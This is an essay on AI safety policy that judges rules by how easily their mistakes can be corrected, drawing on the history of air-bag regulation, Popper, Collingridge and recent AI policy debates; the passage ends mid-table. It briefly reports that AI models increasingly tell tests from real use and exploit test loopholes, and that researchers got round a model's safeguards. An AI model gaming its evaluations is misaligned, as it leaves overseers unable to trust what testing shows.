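# Judging AI safety rules by whether their mistakes can be corrected

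## What does it mean for a society to correct its mistakes about AI?

Lawmakers began to write binding rules for the most capable AI systems in the mid-2020s, when nobody knew well what those systems could do or which of their dangers would matter most. In the United States, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), and California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at the companies that train the largest models. Some of these rules will prove mistaken, and so will some decisions not to make a rule. One way to compare the proposals is to ask how well each would let a society discover and correct its mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper applied this test to politics, and David Collingridge and Aaron Wildavsky later applied versions of it to technology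 and risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

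Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology regulation, think this kind of choice is less stark than it looks. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they argue that it assumes a society has only one chance to set a rule, when in fact people can change rules as they learn more. They don't endorse simply waiting, since they see inaction as a decision that also shapes what happens next. But they concede that agreement on a rule is hard to win and that governing institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules often stay in place despite evidence against them. Almost any rule can change in principle, but whether it does depends on the institutions and procedures for correcting it.

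### The four steps

Error correction is the cycle in which a society notices a bad result, traces its cause, decides on a change and carries it out. The history of the air bag in American cars shows all four steps.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars in the United States, prescribed a crash test for air bags, never a design. A car hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles an hour, once with belted dummies and once with unbelted ones, and the injuries measured on the dummies had to stay below set limits. Air bags that passed this test saved many people but also killed some.

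It took a long time to notice that air bags were killing people. Kahane (2006) recounts in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that laboratory simulations in the 1970s had already shown that a bag could hurt someone very close to it, but analysts at the time expected the benefits to far outweigh the harm for almost everyone except infants. Passenger air bags reached the roads in large numbers from 1991. By the end of 1995, the agency's crash investigators had identified 30 people whom an air bag had killed in crashes they should have survived: 3 infants, 10 older children and 17 drivers. Among children in seats with these early bags, the bag accounted for roughly four in ten deaths in frontal crashes, enough to show up in national statistics. Among drivers it accounted for only about a quarter of one percent, which no analysis of the national totals could have detected,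 so somebody had to examine the individual crashes.

The investigators then had to find the cause. The crashes were slow, and the victims had been within a few inches of the bag as it burst out. Infants in rear-facing seats always sat that close, and unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked. The bags were so forceful because the crash test required them to protect an unbelted adult, which meant filling in less than 50 milliseconds. Protecting the unbelted was a sensible priority in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts. By 1997 about 68 percent wore them, but the test still assumed that most people did not.

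In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers weaken their air bags by 20 to 35 percent on average. Most of the more than 160 comments supported the idea, but the Center for Auto Safety and others warned that an easier test would lead to more adult deaths. NHTSA's own forecast for unbelted adults ranged from almost no extra deaths to 16 percent more. The agency still adopted the change through *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), a temporary amendment that took effect on March 19, the day it was published.

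Manufacturers could make the change quickly because they already had the technology. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99 percent of new cars qualified under the new test. Kahane compared crashes from 1998 to 2003 and found that bags in the newer cars killed children in low-speed crashes at a rate of 62 per billion vehicle-years, against 353 in the older cars, a fall of 83 percent. The overall risk to adults did not change significantly, despite fears of a trade-off. NHTSA (2000) replaced the stopgap with a rule requiring more advanced bags. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule* (2012), the agency had confirmed no child deaths from air bags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

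If any one of these steps had failed, the mistake would have remained. Without the crash investigators, the drivers' deaths would have stayed hidden in the national totals. If the agency had looked no further than the fact that most of the dead children wore no belt, it might have relied on warning labels, but it had required those on new cars from 1994 and the deaths continued. If it had waited until everyone agreed about the risk to adults, it might still not have acted. And if no gentler bag had been ready, the March 1997 decision would have changed very little on the road.

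The first two steps already look unreliable for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Even alert regulators can misjudge the cause of harm. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

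### Two distinctions between kinds of mistake

A rule can let a harm happen that a better rule would have stopped (a mistake of permission) or block a benefit that a better rule would have allowed (a mistake of prohibition). By mid-February 1997, on NHTSA's count, passenger air bags had killed 38 children, while air bags of all kinds had saved an estimated 1,828 people. Leaving the bags as they were was a mistake of permission, but banning them would have been a worse mistake, one of prohibition.

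Mistakes of permission can be easier to see than mistakes of prohibition. Each of the 38 deaths had a crash report, while the 1,828 survivors are known only from an estimate. If the agency had banned air bags, the people who died without them would have looked like ordinary crash victims. A society will therefore probably catch its mistakes of permission sooner, at least where the harm is visible and sudden. A single rule can also involve both mistakes. The old crash test allowed a bag that killed children and discouraged a gentler one, which manufacturers doubted would pass.

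In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks they were supposed to prevent. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as the order implied, allowing its release was a mistake. If other available models could do the same things, as Anthropic and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders believed, the mistake was restricting it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out, the government disclosed no specific threat and published no criteria.

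A mistake can lie in the deployed technology or in the rule that governs it, and fixing one may not fix the other. The air-bag rule changed in a day, but cars with the older bags stayed on the road, and those bags killed another 75 children in low-speed crashes between 1998 and 2003. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to correct. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments treat such models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round their built-in safeguards. If a legislature repealed the rule permitting their release, the copies already downloaded would remain.

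A rule can also be harder to reverse than the AI deployment it governs. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline in an evening because users reached the model through the company's own service. A statute that wrongly banned such a model could take years to repeal. In the air-bag case, Congress had required air bags by law in 1991, so in 1997 the agency could soften the test but not drop the requirement.

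### Three criteria and how to apply them

Reversibility is how quickly, easily and completely someone can undo a decision and its effects. Assessing it means asking who can change the decision, by what procedure and in what time, and what remains afterwards. The Commerce Department reversed the Fable 5 order quickly, in nineteen days through private negotiation, but not completely. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 stayed confined to approved US organisations.

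Decentralised experimentation means that several independent actors try different approaches whose results can be compared. Assessing it means counting the independent trials and then checking that their results are comparable. Three states that copy one text are closer to one trial than to three. Good comparisons can arise without planning. When the agency considered gentler air bags, it looked at an Australian car, the Holden, that already had them. Reeve Bull, who was research director of a US federal body that studies how agencies work, gives another example in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error*. If a rule exempts firms with revenue below $100 million, an agency can compare firms at $99 million with firms at $101 million, which are otherwise nearly identical. He also describes deliberate pilots, in which the agency randomly assigns firms to different rules. Agencies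 learn the most from these pilots, but random assignment raises obvious questions of fairness.

Feedback speed is the time from a decision to when reliable evidence of its effects reaches someone able to change it. Prompt evidence does little good if the decision then takes a decade, so it helps to record the delay at each of the four steps separately. A single total would hide what needs fixing, because slow noticing calls for better reporting, while slow deciding calls for a different procedure. For passenger air bags, noticing the problem took about four years after they arrived in large numbers. Tracing the cause and deciding took another seventeen months, counted from the agency's first public campaign in October 1995. Nearly all new cars had changed within two years after that, though older cars took far longer to leave the road. Seventeen months was fairly quick for car safety but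 may be slow for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour.

The criteria can conflict. Suppose ten states each write their own rule for reporting AI incidents. One counts every attempt at misuse that a company blocks, another counts only deaths, and after a year the first has 400 reports and the second has none. Nobody can tell whether the first state had more trouble or just a wider definition. A shared definition would make the results comparable, but it would also remove much of the variety that made the experiment worth running. The existing state laws tend to be similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the California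 and New York laws. Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Bull grants that firms need some stability to plan, and a rule that changes every few months may never stay in place long enough for anyone to learn whether it worked.

### Five instruments

Most proposals for AI safety law draw on five instruments, and as of late 2026 each instrument appears in at least one law or active proposal.

Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model until an authority approves. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any licence requirement and provides for voluntary government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing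 System* (2026) both call the unpublished framework that followed a licensing system in practice.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. New York's RAISE Act and the California and Illinois laws all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models have exceeded it so far.

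Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would place a duty of care on AI firms. Breach of such a duty is the usual ground for a negligence claim. The draft would also override (pre-empt) state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

In an audit, someone outside an AI company examines its safety claims. Illinois became the first state to require annual audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

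Disclosure is a duty to publish safety information, including reports of incidents, or to submit it to an authority. California's SB 53 imposes this duty, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) names that law as one of the two main models for the Illinois act.

Legislators often combine these instruments. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, uses a compute threshold to determine who must disclose. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the developer and its affiliates also have revenue above $500 million a year, the developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. For models below the threshold, the text encourages incident reports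 but does not require them. An error in the threshold therefore affects the other duties, because a dangerous model trained with less computation would escape both the audit and the mandatory reports.

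## Where does this test come from, and who applies it to AI?

The test began as an argument about democracy. Writers on energy and technology adapted it between the 1970s and the 1990s, and several authors have applied it to AI since 2025. They largely agree that mistakes are unavoidable but disagree about what a government should do while it is still learning.

### Popper on bad rulers and bad policies

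Karl Popper published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945 as an attack on totalitarian thought. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, complained that readers had still not grasped the book's theory of democracy. He wanted to ask how citizens could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, whereas political theorists from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. The best answer he knew was a majority vote that dismisses the government. He thought voters could be wrong about the most important matters and doubted that any constitution could prevent this, but a good one at least lets them dismiss the people they chose.

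The same reasoning applies to laws. On Popper's approach, whether anyone can get rid of an AI law once it has failed matters more than whether experts drafted it or a large majority voted for it. Supporters may cite the experts and the majority in the law's favor, but a bad law can have both.

Dismissal only works if voters know whom to blame. Popper opposed proportional representation for this reason. It tends to produce coalitions, in which each party can blame its partners, and a party that has lost votes may stay in office with the help of a small ally. He preferred two large parties, because a clear defeat pushes the loser to ask what went wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that a two-party system can also make it hard for voters to assign blame, because in the United States the two parties often share control of the government.

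Popper recommended an approach to policy that he called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer picks a concrete problem such as unemployment, changes one institution, compares the result with what he expected and adjusts. Popper objected to remaking a whole society from a blueprint, partly because if a government changes twenty institutions at once and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Planners with enough power to remake a society also tend to silence the critics who could tell them about their failures.

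Small steps do not guarantee learning, however. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* (2024) gives the counterexample of American health care, which the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe as a series of patches, with new reforms meant to fix problems that earlier ones created. According to Econlib, tinkering works where feedback is quick and accurate, where next year resembles this year, and where the person receiving the feedback has a reason to act on it. Car design meets those conditions, but health policy mostly doesn't, and neither does AI policy, since the models change so much from year to year. Popper, though, also told reformers to avoid any change so complex that they could not disentangle its effects, and another reform to a system that has already been patched many times is probably that complex.

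### Collingridge on controlling a technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, took Popper's view that people cannot avoid error and applied it to machines. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. People could easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Today everyone knows about the harms, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it is a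 form of lock-in.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, so he looked for ways to keep later control cheap. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises his related advice that a society should keep several technical options available. It should also favour choices that are insensitive to error, meaning that the outcome is not much worse if the choice was wrong. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, it should prefer options with low fixed costs. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and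 the space shuttle.

Suppose a power company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can build one large plant, which will take all ten years, or twenty small ones, two a year, at a fifth more per megawatt. The large plant is cheaper if the forecast is right, but paying extra for small plants lets the company change course if it's wrong. If demand stops growing after three years, the company will have six working small plants and can stop there. Had it chosen the large plant, it would have to either finish it or write off the part already built.

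Croy objects that nobody can tell in advance whether corrigibility is worth its price. Collingridge admitted that it is usually expensive, but he also held that the consequences of a new technology are unpredictable. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of air pollution or of monitoring it. Corrigibility is attractive because the consequences are unknown, but for the same reason nobody can work out how much to spend on it. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money will have been wasted. Croy would settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible.

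His objection counts against always preferring the more correctable choice, whatever its drawbacks. It is weaker when two choices have similar drawbacks. A legislature can see, without forecasting how AI will develop, that a duty with a review date will be easier to correct than the same duty without one. Genus and Stirling raise a different difficulty. Collingridge advises against decisions that people cannot take in small steps, but some problems, such as climate change, seem to call for fast and very large changes.

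### Wildavsky and Postrel on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies were already too frightened of error. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) asked whether the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant four days earlier had proved him wrong, and answered no. People normally learn by trial and error, but the opponents of nuclear power, he wrote, wanted "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. The steam engine would never have met that standard. Early versions of any machine are unreliable and become safer because users run into the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults hidden.

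He also argued that too much precaution can make disasters larger. Possible harms are endless compared with actual ones, so guarding against all of them is expensive. Small organisations cannot afford it and drop out, which leaves society dependent on a few large ones that all respond in the same way. If something unexpected gets past them, there is little variety left to fall back on. Wildavsky preferred what he called resilience, the ability to overcome trouble after it arrives, which he thought depended on variety.

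Wildavsky supported some prevention. In the letter, he favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and limiting nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he again agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better. The letter gives only a loose guide to how much prevention is needed, which is that the more people trust future generations to choose wisely, the less they need to prevent now. It doesn't specify how dangerous a harm must be to justify prevention, and most of the argument about AI is over that question.

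Virginia Postrel, an American journalist, turned the preference for trial and error into a theory of rules. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), she contrasted "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, with "stasis", a preference for stability and control. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2021), she divides supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who want rules that ban change, and technocrats, who want rules that control its outcome. Postrel still wants rules, and an excerpt in Reason lists five features of those she favours, including that they let people make lasting and enforceable commitments.

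That feature seems to conflict with Collingridge, who wanted decisions that are easy to change. The conflict is smaller if the lasting rule is general. A duty on AI developers to publish their safety plans could stay the same for twenty years while the plans changed every month. A statute that named the required safety tests would need amending whenever somebody invented a better one.

### Toner's criticism of AI safety policy

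Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some critics took her for an enemy of technology. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) says that this description doesn't fit most people who worry about AI safety, who tend to like technology and be comfortable with risky bets. She thinks Postrel's distinction better captures what their critics dislike. In her view, AI safety isn't inherently stasist, but several of its most popular policies are.

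One of them is licensing, which would make developers justify a new model to an authority before training it. For some months in 2023, it was a standard recommendation among people concerned with catastrophic risk. In August of that year, Toner helped to run two workshops on how a licensing system could work, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She also criticises nonproliferation (trying to keep dangerous AI in few hands) and the common assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, or only one. A small number of projects would be easier to oversee and could coordinate more easily in a crisis, but it would also leave fewer independent attempts to compare and put a lot of power in one place.

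She then looks for AI policies that fit Postrel's five features.

| Feature of Postrel's rules | AI policies that Toner thinks fit it |
|---|---|
| People can act on their own knowledge | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| The rules cover simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | None named |
| People can make credible, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits |
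| The rules protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| People can create competing sets of more specific rules within a shared framework | Outside audits |

Toner makes an exception for the most capable open models, whose release she would slow with some precautionary "friction". She calls the exception narrow, but it covers the case that matters most, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. She doesn't specify what the friction would consist of, so it's unclear how narrow the exception is.

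The essay warns about AI as much as it criticizes safety policy. Toner expects safety advocates to reply that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or powerless, and she agrees. Catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control, could end the open society that Postrel wants, but so would a government that took control of everything to prevent those disasters. Toner says she doesn't really have solutions.

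Another objection to her framework is that dynamism has no direction. A society could keep experimenting and get steadily better at making weapons. Toner does favour one kind of steering, speeding up technologies that defend against the dangers of other technologies, but she admits that she cannot easily connect this idea to any of Postrel's five features. It seems that a society needs some judgement about which experiments to encourage, and that general rules will not supply it.

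### Should governments prepare before they regulate?

Adam Thierer, the libertarian writer who recommended Postrel's book to Toner, takes the preference for experiment furthest. He defends "permissionless innovation", under which developers need nobody's approval, and the government enforces existing laws and helps industry agree on voluntary standards.

Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, think this is sound advice for most technologies but not all. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that governments have often regulated badly and that excessive rules probably held back nuclear power, but they point out that nobody wants private citizens to buy nuclear weapons freely. If AI gains military importance on that scale, they argue, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians say, and will do it clumsily if they have not prepared. They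 therefore argue that people who oppose all new rules doubt, without saying so, that AI will ever become so powerful.

Winter and Bullock would also avoid heavy regulation for now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Changing course can also be difficult and costly once a government has committed to an approach. In the meantime, they would build the government's ability to regulate well.

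Their case depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
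4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth assumption separates them from people who would wait and see. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to handle companies' secrets takes time, so if the work starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably finish too late.

Most of the measures they want are ways to gather information. Companies would publish some safety information and report more sensitive facts to the government in confidence, auditors would check the companies' claims, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be tiny. They say an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also want better-paid government experts, more testing of models and stronger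 security against theft. Their legal proposals include trigger rules, definitions that an agency can update, and no federal pre-emption of state AI laws until Congress settles on its own policy.

The "radical" part is the budget. They write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would still be justified many times over.

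A measure that costs *C* and has a probability *p* of producing a benefit *G* is worth funding if *pG* is greater than *C*. At 5 percent, a billion-dollar programme pays for itself if success would be worth more than 20 billion dollars, which is little compared with the value of an industrial revolution. But this calculation leaves out the chance that the measure does harm. If a new power has a 5 percent chance of helping and a 5 percent chance that somebody abuses it and does equal harm, its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock limit the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. That is reasonable, but the case for a measure then depends mainly on whether it meets that condition, and the size of the stakes settles very little.

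### Objections to *Radical Optionality*

Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that an agency with the power to regulate AI may use it too early. They reply that their measures would mostly help officials learn about AI and give them little power to restrict it, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. In a shorter version of the argument for the magazine AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. The events of June 2026 partly support the two lawyers. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without waiting for new legislation, so leaving a government uninformed about AI evidently does not stop it from acting.

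A second objection concerns democracy. An agency can move faster if it skips public comment, but then it learns less about what people want. Winter and Bullock grant that flexibility and public control often conflict, but they answer that an unprepared government is a greater threat to democracy. They are thinking of a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will suddenly take over AI development in a secret crash programme. A government with better information might find alternatives. That seems plausible, though it justifies preparation more than skipping public comment.

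The third objection, which Winter and Bullock find troubling, is that a government might use its new abilities to entrench itself or punish opponents. They left wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the US Department of War misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need those same powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they argue that some abilities, such as skill at testing models, protect citizens without threatening them much.

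This answer weakens their reply about the hammer, which relied on supervision by Congress and the White House. That supervision offers little protection if the White House is the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article made a related criticism, citing a Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026, that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, at will. The reader argued that an agency in that position will struggle to build an expert staff that can test regulatory ideas.

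The last objection is that private bodies could do the job better. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a system of private governance, as have legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Private regulators would be more flexible and could hire more easily. Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that both proposals need a capable government office to license or supervise the private regulators. Companies also answer to their shareholders, and a group of companies cannot force a reckless competitor to obey its standards.

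### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is so abnormal that governments may have to stop companies from releasing dangerous products. They call such measures extraordinary interventions and list three signs of one. The measure restricts people because of harm that somebody expects but nobody has yet demonstrated. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure need not show all three signs, but the more it shows, the stronger its justification should be.

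The Fable 5 order had at least two of the three marks. It restricted Anthropic because of what other people might do with the model, and it did so without any public procedure. It is harder to say whether the order had the remaining mark, because the government never described the harm it feared.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models and then perhaps on published research. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could all fail at once, and a society that had relied on them would have little other protection.

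Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience, by which they mean making society harder to hurt, wherever the attack comes from. Against cyberattacks, a government can pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, it can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. Their main precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws, which outperformed human experts years ago. Anyone could download it, but defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

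The precedent is encouraging but has limits, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They write that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. Websites recover, but Kapoor and Narayanan say less about attacks from which recovery would be slow or impossible. The proposal also requires Congress to find money and many agencies to work together, and they admit that the US government is bad at both.

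### Where people who share the value part company

These writers all value the ability to correct mistakes, so their disagreements must have another source. An example from Winter and Bullock illustrates these disagreements. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reportedly found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released such a model to everyone without warning.

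Suppose another company finishes a similar model next month. Under permissionless innovation, the company decides whether to release it, and the courts deal with any damage. Kapoor and Narayanan might accept a short delay, since they agree that restricting access can help in the short run, but they would want defenders to use all of that time. Winter and Bullock would mainly want the company to tell a government office whose staff understand the report. Toner would probably object most if the company planned to publish the model's parameters.

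How alarming the case looks depends partly on whether society could recover from the worst outcome. Trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes and can try again. Wildavsky's argument applies more or less as he made it if the likely result is a month of disruption at hospitals and banks, but waiting for feedback makes no sense if the result could be as bad as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, where a technology destroys civilisation by default. Toner suspects that most dangers lie between these extremes and depend on how society responds. Winter and Bullock accept the logic of avoiding infinite losses but doubt that it favours restriction, because powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. None of them offers a probability, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

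They also differ, less obviously, in how much they trust government. Libertarians fear that officials will misuse any spare capacity, and Kapoor and Narayanan share some of that fear about emergency powers. But their own programme needs a state at least as competent as the one Winter and Bullock want to build, since a government that can't run a good testing office is unlikely to secure every hospital network in the country. Their better argument is that a failed attempt at resilience does less damage than a failed attempt at control. A badly run programme to fix hospital software wastes money, while a badly run licensing office can block useful products for years.

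They also disagree about how people learn what AI does. Wildavsky held that most faults appear only in use, and the history of security software partly supports him. Winter and Bullock hope to learn a good deal from tests and confidential reports before the public bears the risk. That would be a less harmful way to learn if the tests were reliable, but models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Use gives more realistic evidence, but people learn little from it when the harm is hard to see, as it was for the drivers whom air bags killed.

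People who agree on all of this would still have to decide when preparation should end and regulation begin, which another reader of Bullock's article called the harder problem. Winter and Bullock say only that binding rules may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Researchers already disagree about whether either condition holds, and a government that waits for them to agree could lose the time it hoped to gain by preparing.

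## When is keeping options open worth what it costs?

Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1970s, when their concern was the irreversible destruction of wilderness. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open until people know more. In return, society gives up whatever it would have gained by not waiting. Several economists have recently built models that weigh the two for AI, and they disagree about whether to hurry or wait. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

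### The value of an undeveloped valley

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it in its natural state. The economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment can't be undone, and there is a chance to learn more.

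Suppose a government can dam a valley. If the valley is ordinary, the dam will bring a net gain of 20 million dollars. If it is precious, the dam will bring a net loss of 10 million. The two are equally likely, so building now is worth 5 million on average. But if a survey will settle the question within a year, the government can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary. That is worth 10 million on average, or 9 million after a 10 percent discount for the delay. So the government should wait, even though the dam passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. An official who forgot about the survey would value waiting at only 4.5 million and would build at once. The 4.5 million difference between the two estimates of waiting is the quasi-option value.

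If engineers could remove the dam at no cost, the government could build it now and remove it later if it proved to be a mistake. Waiting also wouldn't help if no survey were coming, because the government would face the same uncertainty later.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". A survey of a valley fits the assumption well. But if people could learn about the dam only by building part of it, they would learn nothing by waiting, and the case for delay would be much weaker. Economists who write about AI disagree about the same assumption.

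### A two-period model of AI adoption

The simplest of the AI models is in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by Joshua Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto. In each of two periods, a government chooses how much of the economy uses AI, from none to all. Full use for one period brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful, and then full use also does damage *d*. The damage is larger than the benefit, so a government that knew AI was harmful would not want it. The government values a gain in the second period at *δ* times the same gain in the first.

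Gans's important assumption is that people learn about the harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that the government finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9. A government that ignores learning adopts AI if the benefit *b* is greater than the expected damage *μd*, which is true when the probability of harm *μ* is below 0.20.

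Now suppose the government can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption yields *b* − *μd* at first. In the second period the government keeps AI only if it is safe, which adds *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. The sum is positive as long as

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9 / 5.9 ≈ 0.32.

At a probability of harm of 0.25, for example, the government expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.675 in the second, so it accepts the early loss to find out whether adoption is harmful. Partial adoption is never best here, because the expected early loss and the chance of a discovery both rise at a constant rate with use.

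If nobody can withdraw AI once the economy has adopted it, the calculation changes. Let *x* be the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period. Three things can happen after that:

- AI is safe, so the government extends it to everyone and gains *b*.
- AI is harmful and the government finds out. It stops expanding but is stuck with the share *x*, and loses *x*(*d* − *b*).
- AI is harmful and the government does not find out. It extends AI to everyone and loses *d* − *b*.

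Adding up both periods gives a total expected value of

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody adopts AI, because then nobody learns anything, and zero again if everybody does, because then there is nothing left to hold back. The total is highest at

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *μd*) / (2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

This reaches 1 (full adoption) only when *μ* is at most *b* / ((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), which here is 1 / 8.6, or about 0.12. When the probability of harm is 0.15, the best first-period level is about 0.73, which is worth 0.51, compared with 0.48 for full adoption and 0.23 for no adoption.

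| Situation | Adopt fully if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|
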